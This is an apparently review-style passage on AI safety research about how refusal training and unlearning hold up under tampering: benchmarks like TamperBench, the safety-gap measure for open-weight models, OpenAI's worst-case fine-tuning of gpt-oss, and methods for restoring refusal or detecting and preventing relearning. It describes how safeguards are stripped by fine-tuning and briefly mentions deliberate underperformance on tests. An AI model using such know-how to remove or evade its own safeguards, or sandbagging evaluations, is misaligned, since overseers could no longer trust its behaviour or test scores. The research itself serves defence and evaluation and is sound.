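*TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark that subjects models to many kinds of tampering, includes the Qwen3 family, which is newer than the 2024 models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. After tampering, Qwen3-4B had an average refusal rate of 15%. The average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 10%, the same as for the base model, which had not been instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned model still gave better harmful answers, because instruction tuning had made it more capable and that improvement survived the tampering.

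Methods designed to make refusals last have had limited success. TAR, the tamper-resistant method from the previous section, raised the refusal rate after tampering from 10% to 38% in TamperBench. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse such techniques.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares phrase matching, which looks for phrases such as "I can't", with an automated classifier that labels replies safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies to harmful requests, about 11%. In most of these cases, the classifier rated a reply safe although it contained no refusal phrase. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models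 in particular, so a study that relies on it can exaggerate how much fine-tuning reduces refusals. A fall from nearly 100% to about 30% is probably too large to be an artefact of counting.

### The gap between a model with safeguards and without

Refusal rates measure how often a model declines requests, but estimating how much dangerous ability the refusals hold back also requires knowing how good the answers would be. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to measure both in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Safeguards are much easier to remove from such models than from models that stay on a company's servers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

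They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capacity between the model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed. Measuring it directly would take a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which they know of no one having built, and which would be risky to publish. They use a product instead:

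effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy on WMDP × compliance rate

The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, as judged by an automated grader. The biology set has 283 requests. Accuracy comes from the same multiple-choice test as in the unlearning experiments, scored the same way, so the model's knowledge is measured separately from its willingness to answer.

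They measured five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and five Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion. On WMDP-Bio, accuracy rose with size from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance changed enormously. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the stripped versions with up to 95%. (Llama-3.3-70B was an exception and complied much more often from the start.)

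The following table shows the arithmetic for the smallest and largest Llama models, assuming compliance of 5% and 95%. These are round, illustrative figures, since measured compliance varies between models. The last row corrects for guessing by replacing accuracy with (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75.

| | Llama 3, 1 billion weights | Llama 3, 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio accuracy | 55% | 85% |
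| Product with safeguards | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Product without safeguards | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Safety gap, corrected for guessing | 0.36 | 0.72 |

With the safeguards on, a model 400 times larger looks no more dangerous. Removing them reveals a gap that widens with model size and doubles after correcting for guessing, because the larger model knows more and its refusals were hiding all of it. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5. TamperBench's results also fit, since the smallest Qwen3 model seemed to resist tampering better than a larger one mainly because its harmful answers were worse.

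The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The product combines willingness to answer dangerous questions with accuracy on harmless ones, so it will be too high if models are worse at the dangerous questions. The models also had only ordinary safeguards, none designed to resist fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did some damage that didn't show up in the multiple-choice scores. On harmless trivia questions, the fine-tuned models' answers were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', with a smaller loss in larger models. A second technique, which edits the weights without training, left answer quality about the same.

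WMDP-Bio scores are also nearing their ceiling. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives scores of 88% to 90% for several 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only a few points above the largest Llama 3. A gap calculated from this test would barely differ between a 2024 model and a 2026 one, even if the newer model can do much more.

The stable accuracy is still good evidence that the released weights contained the biology knowledge before the safeguards were removed. This inference would fail for a model that deliberately underperformed on the knowledge test, but refusal training gives no reason to expect that.

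### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Someone who downloads a model can do more than remove its refusals. In August 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release the weights of its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues studied how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a compute budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

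Training the model to stop refusing cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was then trained further in biology, with specialist data and practice using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system.

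Wallace and colleagues measured risk on OpenAI's own scale, where a "High" rating in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They used OpenAI's closed model o3 as the main comparison because OpenAI had rated it below High in both domains. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

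In biology, the extra training helped substantially on many of the tests. The clearest gain was on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0% because it refused every question, while the retrained model scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after training on data aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

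Scores on professional-level cybersecurity challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In a set of simulated networks, no model made progress without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on worked solutions and letting the model choose among several attempted next steps, but no method raised scores by more than four points. They attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon, which the model's original training was already meant to fix.

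OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the model. METR (2025), an external organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The verdict depends on two comparisons, and each has a weakness. The comparison with o3 helps only if OpenAI set the threshold for High correctly. The comparison with other open-weight models underestimates what an attacker could get from them, because OpenAI did not retrain them. That makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which strengthens the conclusion about added risk. But the test may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, since the training data was fairly small and the tools were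 basic. Wallace and colleagues also note that if each open release has to be only marginally riskier than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one standing out.

### Revealing an ability and adding one

The biology result combines two things. Wallace and colleagues put the improvement down partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability in biology. To keep these apart, let S₀ be the score of the released model, S₁ its score after training that only removes refusals, and S₂ its score after further training in the domain. Then

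S₁ − S₀ = ability revealed

S₂ − S₁ = ability added (plus anything that was still hidden)

Only S₁ − S₀ measures latent capability. S₂ − S₁ measures potential, the capability the model could gain with more data and money. A high S₂ may therefore reflect the attacker's budget as much as the model.

On the cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss never refused, so S₁ and S₀ should be about equal and any gain would have been new ability. The gain was within the margin of error. On the long-form biology questions, S₀ was about zero, so some of the gain must have come from removing refusals, but how much can't be determined from a score taken after all the training. Wallace and colleagues credit most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to the browser, and information that a model looks up on the web doesn't come from its weights.

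The two differences can be hard to separate in practice. Domain training might bring back knowledge that an earlier unlearning step had suppressed, which would then be counted as added knowledge. As with Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, the remedy is to give a comparison model the same training and measure how much it gains. Conversely, training a model to comply could teach it some of the content of its answers. The Safety Gap results suggest this effect is small, because accuracy on the knowledge test stayed about the same.

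Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) describes evaluating its model Muse Spark before and after applying protections. Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out a high chemical and biological risk from its later model Muse Wonder without safeguards, but judged the risk moderate or lower with them. Comparisons like these measure or categorize what the safeguards hold back. They don't address what an attacker could add, which matters less for a model served through Meta's own apps than for one with public weights. For open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that ordinary tests set only a lower bound on the worst case, and that developers should treat capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release.

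### Putting refusal back

If refusal and ability are separate in the weights, it should also be possible to strengthen refusal without retraining the model or changing what it knows. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested this on five publicly available models that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Such fine-tuning tends to weaken refusal even when the data is harmless. Their method, SPECTRA, finds a pattern of activations linked to refusal in the original model and adds it to the fine-tuned model's weights, mainly where those weights respond to harmful requests.

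The table shows each model before and after the edit. The first results column gives the success rate of an automated search for jailbreak text, and the second gives the success rate of harmful requests from the model's own field. The knowledge scores come from a standard test in each field.

| Fine-tuned model | Jailbreak search | Harmful requests in its field | Knowledge of its field | Change in false refusals (points) |
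|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | 77.5% → 77.5% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | 65.2% → 63.0% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% | 66.7% → 70.0% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | 95.5% → 95.5% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | 68.0% → 66.7% | +1.3 |

Attacks succeeded less often on every model, while scores for knowledge of the field changed by a few points at most. Chhabra and colleagues also gave each edited model 1,000 harmless instructions, and false refusals hardly rose. Together with the Safety Gap results, this is fairly strong evidence that changing refusal in either direction leaves knowledge roughly the same.

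"Restoring" is slightly too strong a word for the result. Before the edit, four of the five fine-tuned models still refused at least 99% of plain harmful requests and had mostly lost resistance to jailbreaks. Only the Gemma finance model had started complying with a substantial share of plain requests (21%), which the edit reduced to zero. That model also had the largest side effects, including a five-point drop on a general reading comprehension test. In the Llama finance model, the edit stopped one kind of jailbreak entirely but had no effect on two others. Refusal is therefore only partly separable from ability, at least with this method, and the evidence comes from two small and fairly old model families.

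Chhabra and colleagues also compared two sources for the refusal pattern, using a simpler version of the edit on the Llama medical model. The jailbreak search succeeded 31% of the time with no edit, 25% with the fine-tuned model's own pattern, and 4% with the original model's pattern. They take the effectiveness of the original pattern as evidence that fine-tuning preserves a shared internal structure for refusal. On this account, the medical model kept most of its refusal mechanism, but fine-tuning weakened the signal that triggers it.

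## What can be seen inside a suppressed model without retraining it

Retraining a model to look for a suppressed ability alters its weights, requires suitable text, and leaves some doubt about whether the model recovered an answer or learned it during retraining. Finding the ability by examining the model's internals would avoid most of these problems. Whether this is possible depends on what fine-tuning does to the underlying ability.

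### The wrapper account

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models small and artificial enough for the researchers to know exactly which skills each one had. They built some with Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained others in the ordinary way on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs.

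In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues first trained a model to count letters. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the letter a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The model could either learn to count b or keep counting a and add one. They call the second solution a wrapper. In a wrapper, the model computes g(f(x)), where f is the old skill (here, counting a) and g is a small correction (adding one).

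Accuracy at counting a's fell quickly during fine-tuning, but the skill was still present inside the network. Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose deletion would most improve the counting of a's. Deleting between 5 and 15 of them brought the skill back, while accuracy on the new task fell. They also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the network's activations, and it could still work out the number of a's. In the Tracr models, they could see that the network still attended to a's after it had learned to report b's.

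When the models were then retrained to count "a" again, the skill returned within 1,000 steps if "b" had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if it had been rare. A comparison model that had started out counting "b" and had never counted "a" needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights.

Jain and colleagues found the thinnest wrapper when they fine-tuned with a learning rate a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probe lost accuracy in the version where b had been rare. So the wrapper account describes what mild fine-tuning tends to do, and stronger fine-tuning can damage the skill itself.

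One experiment used small language models that write children's stories, fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. The cleanest comparison is between the models suppressed with the most effective fine-tuning procedure and a model that never saw a twist in pretraining, because all of them began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the suppressed models reached 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate used in the earlier fine-tuning, and the comparison model reached 31%. After 300 steps, the suppressed models reached 81% and 69%, respectively, and the comparison model 44%. After 3,000 steps, the comparison model had caught up. The samples were probably small, since one model's figure fell from 88% to 50% between two measurements.

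None of this involved an unlearning method. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tried three of them on networks so simple that a person can read the stored knowledge from the weights. Each network has two layers and decides whether a row of true-or-false inputs satisfies a formula such as

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)

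Each bracketed clause stands for one concept. After training, the neurons that detect a clause have clearly positive weights on its variables, so the clause can be seen in the weights.

Kodama and colleagues erased one clause at a time, tuning each method so that the network never detected the erased clause but still detected the others. They measured how far the erased clause's weights had turned from their original direction, where 0 means no change and 1 means the new weights are unrelated to the old ones. Then they retrained the networks for up to 60 passes through the data and counted how many passes a network needed to detect the clause 80% of the time again. The table gives medians.

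| Erasure method | Change in the clause's weights | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 passes | 37 passes (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Subtracting the weight change that learning the clause produces | 0.004 | 10 passes | 14 passes (17% never recovered) |
| Teaching a new network from the old one, without the erased clause | 1.013 | 17 passes | never recovered |

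Gradient ascent stopped the network from detecting the clause but left the weights that encode it almost unchanged. In these networks, the weights predict well whether retraining on unrelated clauses will restore detection. It often did when the old encoding survived, and never did when the encoding was gone. But this evidence covers only three methods, and nobody can read a clause from the weights of a large language model.

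Kodama and colleagues also examined the direction in which the weights moved during recovery. After retraining on unrelated clauses, 96% to 100% of the movement lay along the line back to the original weights, whereas random movement would give about 42% on average for a clause of four variables. They conclude that retraining reverses the erasure and that random drift does not explain the recovery. However, part of the alignment may come from symmetry, because training treats the variables in a clause alike and so tends to push their weights up or down together.

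### Why the change is easy to undo in a language model

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a similar pattern in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. For activations on the hazardous text that the model was supposed to forget, a few directions account for most of the variation, and many minor directions account for the rest.

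To see what happens along a direction v, let h₀ be the activation in the original model, hᵤ the activation after unlearning and hᵣ the activation after retraining. Then

recovery along v = ⟨hᵤ − hᵣ, v⟩ ÷ ⟨hᵤ − h₀, v⟩

where the angle brackets measure how much of a change lies along v. A value of 1 means that retraining completely reversed the unlearning in that direction. Gradient ascent changed mostly the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change in the minor directions. Other unlearning methods gave the same pattern.

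Xiao and colleagues also derive this result mathematically. After T steps of retraining, they expect

recovery along v ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along v and c is a constant. Suppose ten steps recover 90% along some dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps recover about 2%, and 90% takes a thousand steps. The derivation treats training as a linear process and assumes that the retraining text varies in the same dominant directions as the forgotten text, so the formula is a rough guide.

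If this is why unlearning fails, forcing the change into the minor directions should make it last. Xiao and colleagues tested this on cybersecurity questions using Deeb and Roger's method, which retrains the model on questions that don't contain the answers to the test questions. The original model scored 57.6%.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge (MMLU, originally 65.1%) |
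|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU, minor directions only | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU with filtered gradients | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU with both changes | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking with both changes | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Filtered gradients, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from each training update. MLP Breaking pushes a layer's outputs away from their original direction. Restricting RMU to the minor directions made almost no difference alone, which counts against the simplest version of the theory. Adding the restriction to filtered gradients helped, and the best combination lost little general knowledge and regained only six points. The dominant directions therefore seem to matter, but a developer has to keep them out of both the weight updates and the training objective.

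An inspector could measure, without retraining the model, how far an unlearning method changed the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether this measurement predicts how much a model will recover.

### Knowledge that the output layer no longer uses

A suppressed model might also compute the right answer internally and fail to pass it on. Image classifiers give the clearest example, because their last step is so simple. Most of the network turns a picture into a list of features, φ(x), and a final layer turns these into one score per class:

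scores = W φ(x) + b

Each class has its own row in W, and the class's score is high when the features point in the same direction as that row. In a well-trained network, the row lines up almost exactly with the average features of the class.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied a range of unlearning methods to make image classifiers forget whole classes of images. Accuracy on the forgotten classes usually dropped to about zero, but the networks' features still separated the forgotten images from the rest. The final layer's weights for the forgotten classes no longer aligned with the features of those classes, while the weights for the retained classes stayed aligned. They got comparable results on the usual tests by retraining only the final layer, so those tests cannot show whether anything deeper has changed.

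A linear probe trained on the features, in effect a new final layer, measured what was left. The table gives its accuracy on the forgotten classes for two image collections.

| Network | One class forgotten (CIFAR-100): output | …probe | 20 classes forgotten (Tiny-ImageNet): output | …probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Training on random labels | 0.0% | 79.0% | 1.0% | 57.8% |
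| SCRUB (selective copying from the original) | 0.2% | 72.4% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| Retrained from the start without the classes | 0.0% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 30.4% |

In the last row, a network that had never seen the CIFAR-100 class did better on the probe than every unlearned network. The features it had learned for the other 99 classes were enough for a probe trained on labelled examples to pick out the missing one. High probe accuracy after forgetting one class therefore doesn't show that any knowledge of the class was left. The comparison is more informative when 20 classes are forgotten, because the probes scored about 25 points higher on the unlearned networks than on the retrained one.

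*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a way to test for remaining knowledge without training a probe. The same question is given to the original language model and the unlearned one, and the unlearned model's activations at one layer are copied into the original model, which then finishes the calculation. If the original model still gives the right answer a high probability, the copied activations must have carried the knowledge, and if the probability falls, they did not.

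Activations copied from any other model will lower the probability somewhat, so Lee and colleagues need a baseline, which they get from a model trained without the forgotten material. At each layer they calculate

share erased = (fall in log-probability with the unlearned model's activations) ÷ (fall with the untaught model's activations)

and limit the result to between 0 and 1. In one example, the answer was "historical fiction", the genre of an invented author. At layer 13 the untaught model's activations cost 1.299 and the unlearned model's 0.299, so the share erased was 0.23. The final score averages these shares, giving more weight to layers where the baseline fall is larger, and skips layers where it is negligible.

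The score was validated on 60 versions of a Llama model with one billion weights, half of which had learned facts about invented authors. Given one model from each half, the score ranked them correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the best test of the models' answers. For 150 unlearned models, skipping the baseline hardly changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.994), so developers can compare methods even when no untaught model exists.

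The depth of unlearning also varied by type of question. In one model that had learned to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors, the share erased was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for all other types, including names and book titles.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a stable score would let developers skip resource-intensive retests after relearning. They found that brief retraining hardly changes the score. To show that the score can replace a relearning test, they would have to compare it with the accuracy each model regained. The facts in their tests were also learned during fine-tuning, so they may be easier to remove than facts learned during pretraining.

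### Does an internal measure predict recovery?

Ataee and Triantafillou did make that comparison. Their framework, TRIAGE, measures how sensitive a model's loss on a body of text is to each of its weights, before and after unlearning. For a weight θᵢ and a body of text C, the sensitivity is

Fᵢ(C) = average over C of (∂Loss/∂θᵢ)²

which is large if a small change in the weight would make a large difference to how well the model predicts the text. Putting the values for all the weights into one long list F, they define the shift caused by unlearning as

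shift(C) = ‖F before − F after‖ ÷ ‖F before‖

The shift is calculated for the hazardous text, for harmless text from the same field, and for general text from Wikipedia. If unlearning worked as intended, the shift should be large for the first and small for the other two. A second measure tracks the curvature of the loss but isn't used to classify models.

The table gives the shifts for seven of Ataee and Triantafillou's versions of Llama-3.1-8B. RSV and LoKU+FILA are also unlearning methods, and adaptive RMU is a variant of RMU. The last three columns are averages or scores from ordinary multiple-choice tests. Accuracy lost and regained is in percentage points on the hazardous questions, and the losses are calculated from the paper's reported accuracies.

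| Method | Shift, hazardous text | Shift, same field | Shift, general text | Accuracy lost | Accuracy regained by retraining | General accuracy (originally 65.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.23% | −0.3 | −0.2 | 65.7% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 5.3 | 5.9 | 64.1% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 16.8 | 15.9 | 62.9% |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 27.6 | 27.4 | 64.7% |
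| Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 30.8 | 30.2 | 61.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 31.4 | 0.0 | 26.8% |
| LoKU+FILA | 14.21% | 14.41% | 12.20% | 33.6 | 1.2 | 25.3% |

TRIAGE sorts these methods into four classes. RSV is a "no-op" because it changed almost nothing. RMU is "partially localized" because its shift was largest on the hazardous text, though only slightly larger than on harmless text from the same field. DPO, NPO and adaptive RMU are "collateral dominant" because their shift on that harmless text was at least as large as on the hazardous text. Gradient ascent and LoKU+FILA are "globally destructive" because their shift on general text was at least three quarters of the larger of their shifts on the hazardous and harmless text. For gradient ascent, the ratio was 2.2.

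Ataee and Triantafillou then gave 11 versions the same short retraining on 50 documents from the forget set. The shift on hazardous text had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained (p = 0.03), where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relationship. Without the three collapsed models, the correlation was 0.68 for the remaining eight (p = 0.06).

The correlation supports the measure less than it appears to, because most of it comes from the difference between the other models and the three that unlearning had barely changed, which had nothing to regain. Among the five models that lost some accuracy without collapsing, the rank correlation between shift and accuracy regained is about −0.3. The DPO model had the largest shift of the five but regained the least accuracy, because it had lost the least.

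The accuracy a model had lost predicts its recovery better than the shift does. Ranking the eight models that did not collapse by accuracy lost gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy regained. The five that had lost accuracy each got back between 95% and 111% of it. Retraining probably did not teach them the answers afresh, because the three unchanged models went through the same retraining and gained less than one point. But all five recovered practically everything, so the experiment had no differences in resistance for an internal measure to predict. Ataee and Triantafillou argue that the shift holds information about recovery that a single accuracy test lacks, but their own accuracy figures for these eight models suggest otherwise.

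The shift on general text is more clearly useful. When a model regains nothing after retraining, as with the gradient-ascent version here, a large shift suggests damage rather than durable unlearning. A test of general knowledge can show the same damage, since both collapsed models in the table scored near chance on it. Damaged models can still regain suppressed knowledge. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied gradient ascent to Zephyr-7B, TRIAGE also classed the result as globally destructive and general accuracy fell to 26%, but retraining still brought back 16.5 points on the hazardous questions.

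TRIAGE may be most useful for finding side effects that accuracy tests miss. DPO shifted the model's sensitivity to harmless text from the same field by 17.8%, while accuracy on questions from that field fell by only 6.6% of its original value. Ataee and Triantafillou leave open whether this shift is hidden damage or a change with no consequences. They recommend using TRIAGE to pick out models that need further behavioural or relearning tests, which is a sensible role for it. It is unlikely to save much time, though, because each TRIAGE evaluation of a smaller model took two to three hours, whereas an unlearning run took 10 to 15 minutes and retraining had the same step limit.

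Researchers also disagree about what sensitivity measures. Lee and colleagues tested a different score based on the same quantity, which compares a model's most sensitive 0.1% of weights with those of an untaught model. The score identified the model with the knowledge only 71% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. They think this is because sensitivity reflects the course of training more than what the model knows.

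### When a reading finds nothing

Deeb and Roger's criterion, that a procedure removes a fact only if the weights carry no information about it, explains why a failed search proves so little. Let Y be the answer, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and R the result of any reading of those weights, such as a probe's output or a TRIAGE score. If the inspector uses no other source of information about Y, then

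I(R; Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y)

because processing the weights cannot add information about the answer. A reading that reveals the answer therefore proves that the weights contained it. A reading that reveals nothing sets the left-hand side to zero, which is compatible with any value on the right. A relearning test on independent facts obeys the same inequality, but it is usually a better search, because training can adjust every weight to bring the answer out, while a probe has to find it in a particular place and form.

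Lee and colleagues compared activation patching with the logit lens on the "historical fiction" question. The logit lens passes a middle layer's activations directly through the model's output layer to see which word comes out as most likely. It showed the answer as completely erased at layers 7 to 13, and its overall score was 0.80. Patching gave 0.21, so most of the knowledge was still recoverable. They attribute the difference to unlearning having rotated or distorted the activations, so that the fixed output layer could no longer decode them but the remaining layers of the original model could.

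Probes are especially likely to fail on a model trained with RMU, because RMU deliberately scrambles the activations on hazardous text. A probe fitted to the original model's activations would no longer fit, and a probe trained on the scrambled ones might find mostly noise. The knowledge would still be recoverable, as Łucki and colleagues showed by editing an RMU model's activations and Xiao and colleagues showed by retraining theirs. A failed probe on an RMU model is therefore almost no evidence that the knowledge is gone.

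TRIAGE can also miss suppression. On Qwen3-32B, adaptive RMU lowered the biology score from 81.5% to 74.5% and the cybersecurity score from 60.1% to 56.5%. Ataee and Triantafillou classed the result as a no-op, meaning every shift was below 1.5%. Retraining then raised the scores by six points on average, slightly more than the model had lost.

Most of these methods also require the original model. Activation patching, TRIAGE and the analysis of dominant directions all compare it with the suppressed model. Anyone who has the original can learn more about the ability by testing it directly than by studying the traces left in the suppressed model. The comparison is still useful to a developer who wants to know how deep an unlearning method goes. An outside inspector who has only the suppressed weights can train probes on them, with the weaknesses described above, or retrain the model.

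## Comparisons with models that never learned the material

A tester can mistake new learning for recovery, because enough training teaches almost any model almost anything. To call an ability latent is to claim that the model regains it faster than a model that starts without it, and testing the claim requires a model of that second kind. Researchers call it an oracle: a model trained from the start on the original model's data with the unwanted material left out. If n is the number of training steps that a model needs to reach a chosen score on the unwanted skill, then

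head start = n(oracle) ÷ n(suppressed model)

A head start of 1 means the suppressed model relearns the skill no faster than a model that never had it, and a head start of 5 means it relearns five times as fast.

The oracle's score is also the right target for unlearning. That score may be well above chance, as Gao and colleagues found when they probed a network that had never seen the forgotten class. A method that pushed the score lower would be hiding information that any similar network can work out.

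Building an oracle requires a second complete training run and a reliable way to find the unwanted text, so nearly all the evidence comes from small models.

### Equal behaviour from unequal weights

Most unlearning methods try to change what a model outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much this can achieve under ideal conditions, where the developer already has an oracle to imitate. (They are a different team from Lee, Kim and Jo, who devised the activation-patching score.)

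The experiments used two pairs of models. In the language pair, the reference model had 100 million weights and trained on one billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and one billion of Korean. Its oracle had the same design but trained only on the English, so Korean stood in for the dangerous knowledge. In the arithmetic pair, multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, and addition and subtraction were the skills to keep. That oracle trained on extra English text in place of the unwanted problems.

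Lee and colleagues then trained each reference model to copy its oracle's predictions, on both the wanted and the unwanted material. The training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) × log( P(w) ÷ Q(w) )

Here P(w) is the probability the oracle gives w as the next token, Q(w) is the copying model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the oracle gives two candidates 0.9 and 0.1, and the copying model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. It is zero only if the models give every token the same probability. By the end of training, the divergence was close to zero in both pairs, so the reference model now predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had hardly seen any.

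As a control, the researchers trained another model to copy the same oracle, starting from random weights. They then retrained all three models (the oracle and its two copies) on the unwanted material for 500 steps. They did this at several learning rates and compared the models under whichever rate worked best.

The copy that began as the reference model relearned the unwanted skill much faster than the oracle at every learning rate. The copy that began from random weights relearned at close to the oracle's pace. The copies had the same teacher and training objective and differed only in their starting weights, so the faster relearning must have come from what the reference model had learned earlier, which the copying had hidden but not erased.

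Two models can thus behave almost identically while their weights store different information. This complicates any standard of unlearning that testers check through outputs. A reference model that copies its oracle would meet the definition that Yoon, Jun and No propose if "indistinguishable" referred only to answers, but not if it also covered relearning.

The models agreed on text similar to their training material, but Lee and colleagues did not rule out that some prompt could tell them apart. Korean made up half of the reference model's pretraining, whereas dangerous biology is a tiny part of a real model's. The size of the head start could be quite different for knowledge that appeared only occasionally in a model's training data.

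### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. Because a copy that started from random weights relearned slowly, Lee and colleagues tried using distillation to remove skills. They replaced the oracle, which a developer would rarely have, with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning.

The three unlearning methods tested were gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and maximising entropy (MaxEnt), which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on unwanted text. Each unlearned model then served as the teacher for a student with the same architecture and random initial weights. In all cases the students learned the unwanted skill more slowly than their teachers relearned it, and some came close to the oracle. This is because the teacher still has the skill in its weights but doesn't show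 it in its outputs, and the student learns only from those outputs.

The result of distillation depends on the teacher's quality. In arithmetic, the RMU model solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, while the MaxEnt model solved 80% and 1.3%. Distilling the RMU model gave a less impressive result.

Labelling costs very little with this method, because the unlearning step used labelled examples equal to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data and the distillation step used unlabelled text. But training a new model from random weights costs a great deal. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper version, called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights part of the way towards randomness, then repairs the model by distillation from the undamaged version. The damage step is

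θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

where

- θ_suppressed is the set of weights after ordinary unlearning, and θ_perturbed is the damaged set.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to give up.
- N is a set of random numbers of the kind used to start a new network.
- β sets the size of that noise.

With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α = β = 1 they are reset to a random initialization. Lee and colleagues used α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 in their main comparison of methods. At these settings, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.30 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.218. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights, which fits the finding that α mattered much more than β.

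To measure the trade-off, they compared each UNDO model with the model before damage and with the oracle:

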